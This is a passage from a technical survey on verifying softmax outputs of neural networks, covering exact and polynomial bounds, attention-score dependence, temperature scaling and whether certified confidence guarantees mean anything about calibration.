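with the coefficients (1, -1, 0). In May 2026, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, showed how to compute the exact minimum of any such sum when each logit has its own range. Let y_j = exp(z_j), which also has a lowest and a highest value. The sum then becomes

(c_1·y_1 + … + c_n·y_n) / (y_1 + … + y_n).

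This is an average of the coefficients in which y_j determines how much c_j counts.

The minimum lies at a corner of the box. To see why, change one y_i and hold the others constant. The expression has the form (c_i·y_i + A) / (y_i + D), and its derivative is

(c_i·D - A) / (y_i + D)².

The sign of the derivative does not depend on y_i. Raising a logit pulls the average towards that class's coefficient, so the average moves in one direction throughout the logit's range and is at least as low at one end as at any point inside. Starting from any minimum, we can therefore move each logit in turn to an end of its range without increasing the average, and finish at a corner.

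A box has 2^n corners, about a million for 20 classes, but sorting the coefficients leaves only a few to check. Let ρ be the minimum. Multiplying the inequality "average ≥ ρ" by the denominator gives

sum over j of (c_j - ρ)·y_j ≥ 0

everywhere in the box, with equality at the minimum. Each y_j appears in its own term, so the smallest value of the sum requires the highest logit for every class with c_j below ρ and the lowest logit for every class with c_j above ρ. If c_j equals ρ, the logit makes no difference. Once the classes are in order of their coefficients, the solution consists of upper ends up to some position and lower ends after it. The value of ρ is unknown in advance, but there are only n + 1 positions to try.

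For p_1 - p_2 in the three-class box, the order is class 2, class 3, class 1, and the candidates are:

| Classes at the upper end | Logits | p_1 - p_2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, -1) | 0.730 |
| 2 | (2, 1, -1) | 0.446 |
| 2 and 3 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.421 |
| All | (3, 1, 0) | 0.730 |

Sorting takes on the order of n·log n steps, and running totals make each candidate quick to evaluate. With 16 logits, the method took 0.0004 seconds, compared with 0.114 seconds for checking every corner. With 128 logits, it took 0.005 seconds. Rezazadeh and Davoodi acknowledge that the corner property is a classical result about ratios of linear functions. Their contribution is the reduction to n + 1 candidates.

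Softmax attains the minimum value somewhere in the box, so no sound method that uses only the coefficients and the logit ranges can return a higher lower bound. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0), the method returns the interval bound on p_1, so it cannot prove a higher confidence threshold than interval bounds can.

Bounds on an expected cost benefit more from keeping this dependence. Suppose a system acts as if class 1 were correct, and the mistake costs 1 if the true class is 2 and 10 if it is 3. If the network's probabilities are right, the expected cost is p_2 + 10·p_3. Over the three-class box, separate intervals give an upper bound of 1.32, and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 lowers it to 1.29. The exact maximum is 1.17, at the logits (2, 0, 0). Class 2's logit is at the bottom of its range there because its cost of 1 is below the expected cost, so raising the logit would lower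 the expected cost.

### Comparison with other relaxations

Earlier relaxations bound each probability without using the coefficients. For p_1 - p_2 in the three-class box, the convex bounds of Wei and colleagues give 0.413, roughly halfway between the interval and exact results.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi compared their method with the log-sum-exp bounds on 600 random attention problems for each number of logits. They also included GaLileo, a linear softmax relaxation from 2024, which they had to reimplement because its code is not public. The table gives the average lower bound on the quantity to be proved positive, and higher is better:

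| Logits | Log-sum-exp | GaLileo | Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | -0.270 | -0.216 | -0.202 |
| 16 | -0.539 | -0.460 | -0.428 |
| 128 | -0.667 | Not tested | -0.532 |

With 16 logits, GaLileo took 19.2 seconds and Vertex-Softmax took 0.03. With 128, the log-sum-exp bounds took 2.0 seconds and Vertex-Softmax took 0.08. But the average bound remained negative, and neither the log-sum-exp bounds nor Vertex-Softmax proved any case with 128 logits. The exact softmax step reduced the distance between the bound and the strongest attack by only about a fifth, from 0.677 to 0.543.

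Rezazadeh and Davoodi then built the method into a verifier based on CROWN, the linear bound propagation behind α,β-CROWN. They tested it on small attention networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1. With 16 image patches and changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the new verifier certified 77.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. They also tested slower methods on small attention blocks, including α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of CROWN's linear bounds, and branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases.

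| Test | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, width 16, ε = 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 tokens, width 32, ε = 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Block with residual connection, ε = 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | Not tested | 33.7% |
| Block with residual connection, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 6.7% | Not tested | 16.3% |
| Seconds per case | 0.16 to 0.19 | 1.5 to 3.7 | 268 to 395 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

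Each percentage for 4 tokens comes from only 24 cases. Branch and bound could in principle overtake the other methods, but it reached its 600-second time limit on many of these cases.

These gains do not carry over directly to a softmax at the end of a network. In an attention layer, the coefficients come from other parts of the network, and their ranges loosen the bound further. On a tiny example with one row of attention, solving softmax exactly improved the bound by 0.048 over log-sum-exp. Treating the logits as independent still loosened the bound by 0.048, and bounding the coefficients loosened it by 0.157. For output probabilities, the user fixes the coefficients, so the remaining looseness at the softmax step comes from ignoring the dependence between logits.

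### Logits that move together

Vertex-Softmax uses only the range of each logit. In the earlier network, the logits are 2, h and -h, where h is between 0 and 1, and the smallest lead of class 1 over class 2 is 0.446, at h = 1. Vertex-Softmax gives 0.421 because it also allows z_2 = 1 together with z_3 = 0. Separate probability intervals give 0.406. In this network, ignoring the connection between the logits loosens the bound more than treating the probabilities separately does.

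Bounding the differences between logits, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did, keeps part of this connection. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to attention scores, the logits of an attention layer's softmax, which are products of varying quantities. For example, let

- z_1 = (1 + 0.5·a)·(2 + 0.5·b)
- z_2 = (1 + 0.5·a)·(1 + 0.5·b)

with a and b between -1 and 1. Separately, z_1 ranges from 0.75 to 3.75 and z_2 from 0.25 to 2.25, so their difference seems to range from -1.5 to 3.5. But the terms with b cancel on subtraction and leave 1 + 0.5·a, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. If these were the logits of a two-class network, the lower bound on the confidence in class 1 would rise from 0.18 to 0.62.

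Usually some products remain after the subtraction, so the tool has to bound a quadratic function of many variables. Zhang and colleagues say that a search from several starting points gives the exact range, but such a search can miss the true maximum, which would make the range too narrow and the bound unsound. They also give a formula that is always sound. It adds the absolute values of all the coefficients to the constant term, except that a squared variable counts only if its coefficient is positive, because a square is never negative. In the first layer of their test networks, this bound was within 0.5% of the worst case that an attack could find.

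### Softmax on polynomial zonotopes

An ordinary zonotope cannot represent the product a·b, because its directions have only single weights. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the weights, so sums and products of such sets are exact. Softmax still needs an approximation. In November 2026, *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* introduced one that works in three steps. For class 1 of three:

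1. Subtract the logits: d_2 = z_2 - z_1 and d_3 = z_3 - z_1. This step is exact.
2. Compute the log-sum-exp of these differences as L = d_2 + softplus(d_3 - d_2), where softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)).
3. Compute p_1 = sigmoid(-L).

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues started from the same sigmoid formula but replaced log-sum-exp with a maximum. In the method described here, softplus and sigmoid each take a single number, so the tool can replace each with a polynomial plus an error band. The more direct formula 1 / (1 + exp(d_2) + exp(d_3)) works less well because, on wide ranges, the approximated denominator can include zero, which leaves no bound.

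All the probabilities are then polynomials in the same weights, so much of their dependence survives. Two classes with a margin of a, between -1 and 1, show the effect. The line 0.5 + 0.231·a differs from the sigmoid by at most 0.0071, so

- p_1 = 0.5 + 0.231·a, give or take 0.0071
- p_2 = 0.5 - 0.231·a, give or take 0.0071

Suppose a network has two classes and the difference between their logits, a, lies between -1 and 1. The first class's probability is then within 0.007 of 0.5 + 0.232a, and the second's is within 0.007 of 0.5 - 0.232a. Adding these bounds cancels a and gives a sum between 0.986 and 1.014. Separate intervals, from 0.269 to 0.731 for each class, would allow any sum from 0.538 to 1.462.

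The choice of polynomial matters on wide ranges. A Taylor polynomial matches the function at the centre of the range, and the sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 diverges at distances beyond π. A Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole range. For the sigmoid between -4 and 4, the largest error at degree 4 is 0.82 with Taylor and 0.031 with Chebyshev. At degree 8, the Chebyshev error falls to 0.0018, while the Taylor error grows to 2.1, which is more than the sigmoid's entire output range.

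The paper proves that the resulting sets contain every softmax output and that the lower bounds on differences such as p_1 - p_2 are sound. The proof relies on explicit formulas for each polynomial's largest error. The theorem statement also includes a check against 200,000 samples per setting, which found no violation. This check tests the implementation and is not part of the proof.

### How precise the polynomial bounds are

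One test uses three logits centred at 1.5, 0 and -1, each varying independently by up to r. The task is to prove from the probabilities that class 1 always has the highest probability, for as large an r as possible. The exact limit is 0.75, where z_1 and z_2 can be equal. The interval row marked "corners" was calculated with the exact interval bounds and does not appear in the paper.

| Method | Largest r proved |
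|---|---|
| Exact | 0.750 |
| Intervals, from the corners of the box | 0.69 |
| Chebyshev, degree 2 | 0.654 |
| Chebyshev, degree 4 | 0.622 |
| Chebyshev, degree 8 | 0.613 |
| Taylor, degree 4 | 0.610 |
| Taylor, degree 8 | 0.612 |
| Intervals, as reported in the paper | 0.456 |

The paper's interval result matches the result of passing ranges through the three steps above, which counts the same logit's range more than once. The exact intervals do better than every polynomial in the table, and Vertex-Softmax would reach 0.75. This is the least favourable test for polynomial zonotopes, because the logits are independent and there is no dependence between them to preserve.

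Raising the polynomial's degree does not help here either, because the sets keep only terms up to total degree 3 and the tool converts any higher-degree terms into extra error.

The paper's second test, on a trained three-class network with 90% accuracy, measures how far the logits can vary while the top class provably keeps a probability above 0.5. Chebyshev polynomials allowed 1.23 times as much variation as Taylor polynomials of the same degree. If the logits vary independently in this test too, the interval bound is exact and neither polynomial can improve on it.

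The method looks better when the logits depend on each other. For one such set, the Chebyshev enclosure at degree 8 covered 1.3 times the area of the true outputs, compared with 3.6 times for Taylor and 6.3 times for a linear approximation. These ratios come from a prototype and appear to use measured errors instead of proved ones, so they indicate precision but are not certified bounds. All the softmax results are for three classes, and each additional class would need another softplus step with its own error.

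### Earlier sound treatments of softmax

The paper's section on softmax wrongly says that the literature contained no sound set-level treatment. The paper's abstract contradicts this by acknowledging earlier linear relaxations. The linear bounds of Shi and colleagues were already sound, and Bonaert and colleagues passed zonotopes, which are sets, through softmax in 2021.

In the abstract, the two authors make the narrower claim that, to their knowledge, this is the first polynomial treatment. Even that needs qualification, because two months earlier they and their colleagues, in a paper led by Zhang, had reported that Ladner, Mhadhbi and Althoff extended polynomial zonotopes to small transformers in 2025. The method in Zhang and colleagues' paper also represents attention weights as polynomials with an error term. The November paper's clearer contribution is a set of higher-degree polynomials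 whose proved errors stay small on wide logit ranges.

### Paying for precision

Much of the looseness arises before softmax, and removing it there can take far more time than an exact softmax step. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds on the products that produce attention scores. For x and y between 0 and 1, both x and y are upper bounds on x·y. The smaller of the two is tighter, but it is not linear. Liu and colleagues write it with a ReLU:

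min(x, y) = x - ReLU(x - y).

ReLU(v) is at least α·v for any α between 0 and 1, so (1 - α)·x + α·y is also a sound upper bound, and it is linear. Shi and colleagues' earlier bounds correspond to α = 0. One version of the new tool sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule, and another adjusts all of them repeatedly to improve the final bound.

Across 1,400 tasks on text classifiers, the rule certified word changes up to 1.8 times as large as the earlier method could, and took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long. The repeated adjustment certified changes up to 3.6 times as large but took 33 to 97 times as long. The gains were largest for networks with six layers, and there was little or no gain with one layer. For the six-layer networks, the average time on film reviews rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

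The ReLU identity applies to any pair of linear upper bounds. A tool could use it at the output to combine the interval and linear upper bounds on a probability, although Liu and colleagues tested it only on products.

A method can also gain precision by weakening the guarantee. To reach deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate everything before the layer in question by a linear function, estimate the error from 30 sampled points, and multiply it by a safety factor. Sampling does not prove a bound on the error, although they describe all their certificates as sound. With a factor of 1.5, an attack changed GPT-2's predicted next word in two cases that the tool had certified. After they raised the factor to 2, attacks found no more such cases, but the share certified at the largest perturbation fell from 54% to 40%.

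The error also has a proved bound, but it is much looser than the sampled estimate. On a small four-layer network, the estimate, with a safety factor of 1.5, was at most 1.33% of the proved bound. At the deepest layer, with ε = 0.01, the estimate was 0.22 and the proved bound was 249.

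## What a verified confidence threshold says about a network

Tighter bounds bring the proven confidence closer to the network's true confidence, but they don't establish what that confidence means. Confidence depends on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect the predicted class.

### The scale of the logits

A confidence of 0.9 requires a margin of at least 2.20 over every other class. Doubling the logits doubles every margin, so an original margin of 1.10 then meets that requirement. With two classes, the doubling raises the confidence of an input with that original margin from 0.75 to 0.9.

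Doubling the logits can reverse the result of a verification. The network with a single input x and the logits x and 0 is globally robust at τ = 0.9 for ε = 1.5, because its confidence exceeds 0.9 only at distances above 2.20 from the decision boundary at x = 0. The logits 2·x and 0 classify every input the same way, but confidence now exceeds 0.9 at any distance above 1.10. The property therefore fails for the inputs 1.2 and -0.3, which are 1.5 apart and in different classes, because the confidence at 1.2 is 0.92.

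The German Credit network from 2024 would behave the same way. It passes at a threshold of 0.8, but if its logits were doubled, that threshold would correspond to 0.67 on the original scale, where Marabou found counterexamples.

Rescaling the logits can make any ReLU network that predicts more than one class over a box of inputs pass or fail at 0.9. Dividing them by a large enough number keeps the confidence below 0.9 for every input, so the property holds trivially. The property fails when they are multiplied by a number large enough to push the confidence above 0.9 for inputs very close to a decision boundary.

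With three or more classes, rescaling the logits can even change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. An input with margins of 1 and 10 over the other two classes has a confidence of 0.73, and one with margins of 1.5 and 1.5 has 0.69. Doubling the logits raises these to 0.88 and 0.91, which reverses their order. Adjusting the confidence threshold therefore cannot exactly undo a change of scale.

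### Temperature scaling and calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence over bins of predictions with similar confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions.

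Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found calibration errors of 4% to 10% in most of the networks they tested in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number, the temperature, which they chose to minimize negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Finding it took a fraction of a second. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this reduced the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any predicted class. A more flexible version with a separate factor for each class gave nearly the same factor for every class, so the miscalibration was mostly due to the overall scale of the logits.

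The scale is partly a by-product of training. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident. In one run, Guo and colleagues saw the test error fall from 29% to 27% while the probabilities overfitted. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) examines the elementary properties of temperature scaling.

Tools that replace the threshold with a margin can account for temperature easily. At temperature T, a threshold τ corresponds to a margin of T·log(τ / (1 - τ)) between the original logits. A proof for the original network therefore also covers the rescaled one, at a different threshold:

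| T | Original margin needed for τ = 0.9 | Threshold covered by a proof at an original margin of 2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (doubled logits) | 1.10 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 8.79 | 0.634 |

Calibrating an overconfident network uses a temperature T above 1. The existing proof then covers a lower confidence threshold, which is a stronger result. For an underconfident network, T is below 1, and the proof no longer covers the 0.9 threshold.

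### High confidence far from the training data

Calibration describes average behavior on data like the held-out set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far from that data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and its logits are linear within each. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers moves it along a straight line that eventually stays in one region, where the logits change at constant rates. Unless two classes have identical slopes in that region, the largest logit's lead over the others keeps growing in almost every direction, and confidence approaches 1.

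Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing the logits by T only increases the distance at which confidence becomes high. The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values are bounded and verifiers work on boxes. Hein and colleagues still found the same problem in practice. They multiplied random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range, and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

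Training can reduce the problem. When Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise images and their worst nearby variations, the share fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the test error fell from 8.9% to 8.4%. For house numbers, however, half the noise images still had a confidence above 95%. Their theorem also applies to the retrained networks. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), instead changes the architecture by adding an extra class, and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

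A global robustness proof can hold even if the network is highly confident on meaningless inputs. For example, the network with logits x and 0 satisfies the property, although it becomes arbitrarily confident far from the boundary. The property depends on how fast the margins between logits change. If the difference between any two logits changes by at most L per unit of input distance, the property holds for every ε below log(τ / (1 - τ)) / L. Every ReLU network has such an L because it has finitely many linear regions.

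The proof for the activity-recognition network HAR covers every combination of values for its 561 inputs, but hardly any of these combinations resemble a sensor recording, which limits what users can conclude from the proof. The threshold is meant to select inputs that the network can classify reliably, but it may also select noise. For noise, the proof guarantees only that a meaningless answer is stable. A counterexample may also consist of two inputs that would never occur in use.

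### Calibration as a separate task

Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on the network's confidence. They leave this limitation to research on training calibrated networks, which they call an "orthogonal direction of research". Treating the two problems separately is reasonable if calibration comes first. A developer can choose the temperature T on held-out data, fix it, and then verify the rescaled network. The scale is then no longer arbitrary, and predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time on similar data.

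Calibrating a network after verification, though, changes the property that the proof covers. The unfavorable direction, with T below 1, occurs in practice. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) altered images to raise the confidence of an adversarially trained ImageNet network (one trained on altered images) without changing its predictions. Its calibration error fell from 9.03% to 0.91%, which suggests that it had been underconfident.

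Calibration also cannot support a claim about the whole input space. It compares predictions with correct labels over a distribution of inputs, and a noise image has no correct label. Even for ordinary images, Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test data come from the same distribution.

A well-calibrated network can have no inputs that a confidence guarantee covers. The average confidence of a calibrated network equals its accuracy, and the German Credit network is 71% accurate. If its confidence never exceeds 0.75, as the robustness result for all distances implies, it could be well calibrated and still have no inputs that meet a threshold of 0.9. The 2024 paper's reply, that an accurate network should not have low confidence, works for a calibrated network only when the threshold is below the accuracy, because the average confidence is then above the threshold and so at least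 one input's confidence must be too.

### Empty guarantees

A network that never reaches the confidence threshold satisfies both versions of global robustness, however it classifies inputs. Even an accurate network can stay below the threshold if its pre-softmax outputs are too small in scale. The MNIST networks that Afzal and colleagues tested are a likely example. Their confidence was about 23%, and multiplying those outputs by 10 would raise it to about 99.96%.

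Athavale and colleagues list this risk as a limitation of confidence-based robustness. TwoSafe checks the centres of the zonotopes it processes but does not otherwise search for inputs above the confidence threshold. These checks found confident inputs for every network except ACAS Xu.

The check is weak because it tests only the centre of each part of the input space. On HAR, TwoSafe needed no splits for its proofs, so the check tested only the point where all 561 inputs are 0. If the network were confident there, the guarantee would not be strictly empty, but the network might still never be confident on a real recording. The paper also reports the outcome for each network rather than for each threshold, and an input with a confidence of 0.7 does not show that the guarantee at τ = 0.99 applies to any input.

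On ACAS Xu, the failure to find a confident input is more informative. TwoSafe's splits for the symmetric property at τ = 0.6 produced about 338,000 zonotopes. If it checked every centre, none had a confidence above 0.6. This does not prove that the guarantee is empty, but it makes that a serious possibility.

A better check would start by running the network on a test set, which takes little time, and measuring the share of inputs in each class with confidence above τ. The check should use the real softmax, since with five classes a margin of 2.20 can mean a confidence of only 0.69. For the symmetric property, at least two classes need inputs above τ, because the property compares confident inputs in different classes.

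If no test input exceeds τ, the tool could search for one by repeatedly changing an input to raise its confidence, as Hein and colleagues did with noise images. If that fails, it could try to prove that none exists. TwoSafe's linear programs already contain the necessary margin constraints. If the constraints on the first run alone have no solution for any class in any part of the input space, the guarantee applies to no input.

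Properties of a single image avoid much of this problem. For strong robustness, Afzal and colleagues compute the confidence on the original image before verification, so the user knows whether the condition applies.

### Certified calibration

Small changes to the inputs can greatly worsen a network's calibration without changing any predicted class. Emde and colleagues raised the calibration error of an ordinary ImageNet network from 3.70% to 47.23% by changing each pixel by at most 2/255. They then looked for the worst calibration that such changes could cause.

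For each prediction, the method needs guarantees that the class stays the same within a given radius and that the confidence stays between two limits. It gets both from randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an input. The guarantees apply to the smoothed network and hold with high probability, based on 100,000 samples per image.

The version of the Brier score they use averages the squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 or 0), so the worst score comes from setting confidence to its lower limit for every correct prediction and its upper limit for every wrong one.

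Calibration error is harder to bound than the Brier score because gaps between confidence and correctness can cancel within a bin. Suppose ten predictions share a bin, eight are correct, and each confidence can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85. The Brier score is worst when the correct predictions have confidence 0.75 and the wrong ones have 0.85. The average confidence is then 0.77, which is 0.03 below the accuracy of 0.8. Moving all ten to 0.75 gives a larger gap of 0.05. An attack can also move predictions into other bins.

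Emde and colleagues therefore write the problem as a mixed-integer program that chooses a bin and a confidence for every prediction. They solve it approximately and can miss the worst case, so the result is not a guaranteed bound. The table gives these estimates for CIFAR-10, where the radius is the Euclidean length of the change to an image. The last two columns are for networks trained further against attacks on calibration.

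| Radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Brier-score attacks | Calibration-error attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 9.97% | 10.06% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.07% | 27.22% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 41.32% | 42.16% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 52.13% | 47.08% |

The additional training helps at larger radii, but at a radius of 0.5 the estimated worst-case error is still above 40%. With an error that large, a confidence of 0.9 would be a poor guide to accuracy. On ImageNet, the same training improved the results by only 1 to 2%.

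*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis et al., 2026) bounds the calibration error of existing medical image classifiers without smoothing or retraining. For each confidence bin, the bound is the sum of the error measured on unaltered images, a statistical allowance for the limited number of images, and the radius times the steepest confidence slope found at any image in the bin.

The slope at an image can be much smaller than the slope nearby, so this last term is not a bound. Take a two-class network with logits 50·x and 0. At x = 0.092 its confidence is 0.99, and extrapolating from the slope there gives a change of at most 0.05 within a radius of 0.1. But confidence falls to 0.5 at the decision boundary, x = 0, which is within that radius.

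The statistical term covers sampling error but not the accuracy that can be lost when an attack changes predicted classes. An attack cannot change the predicted class while confidence stays above 0.5, but it can in lower bins. Because some bins contain too few images, Fillioux and colleagues use one allowance for all bins, which can understate the uncertainty in those with few images.

In tests with a radius of 0.1, the measured error stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers, compared with fewer than half for two simpler methods. But the bounds were loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. The bounds for another network, ResNet-18, held in only 23% to 57% of bins on three datasets whose test images differ from the validation images.
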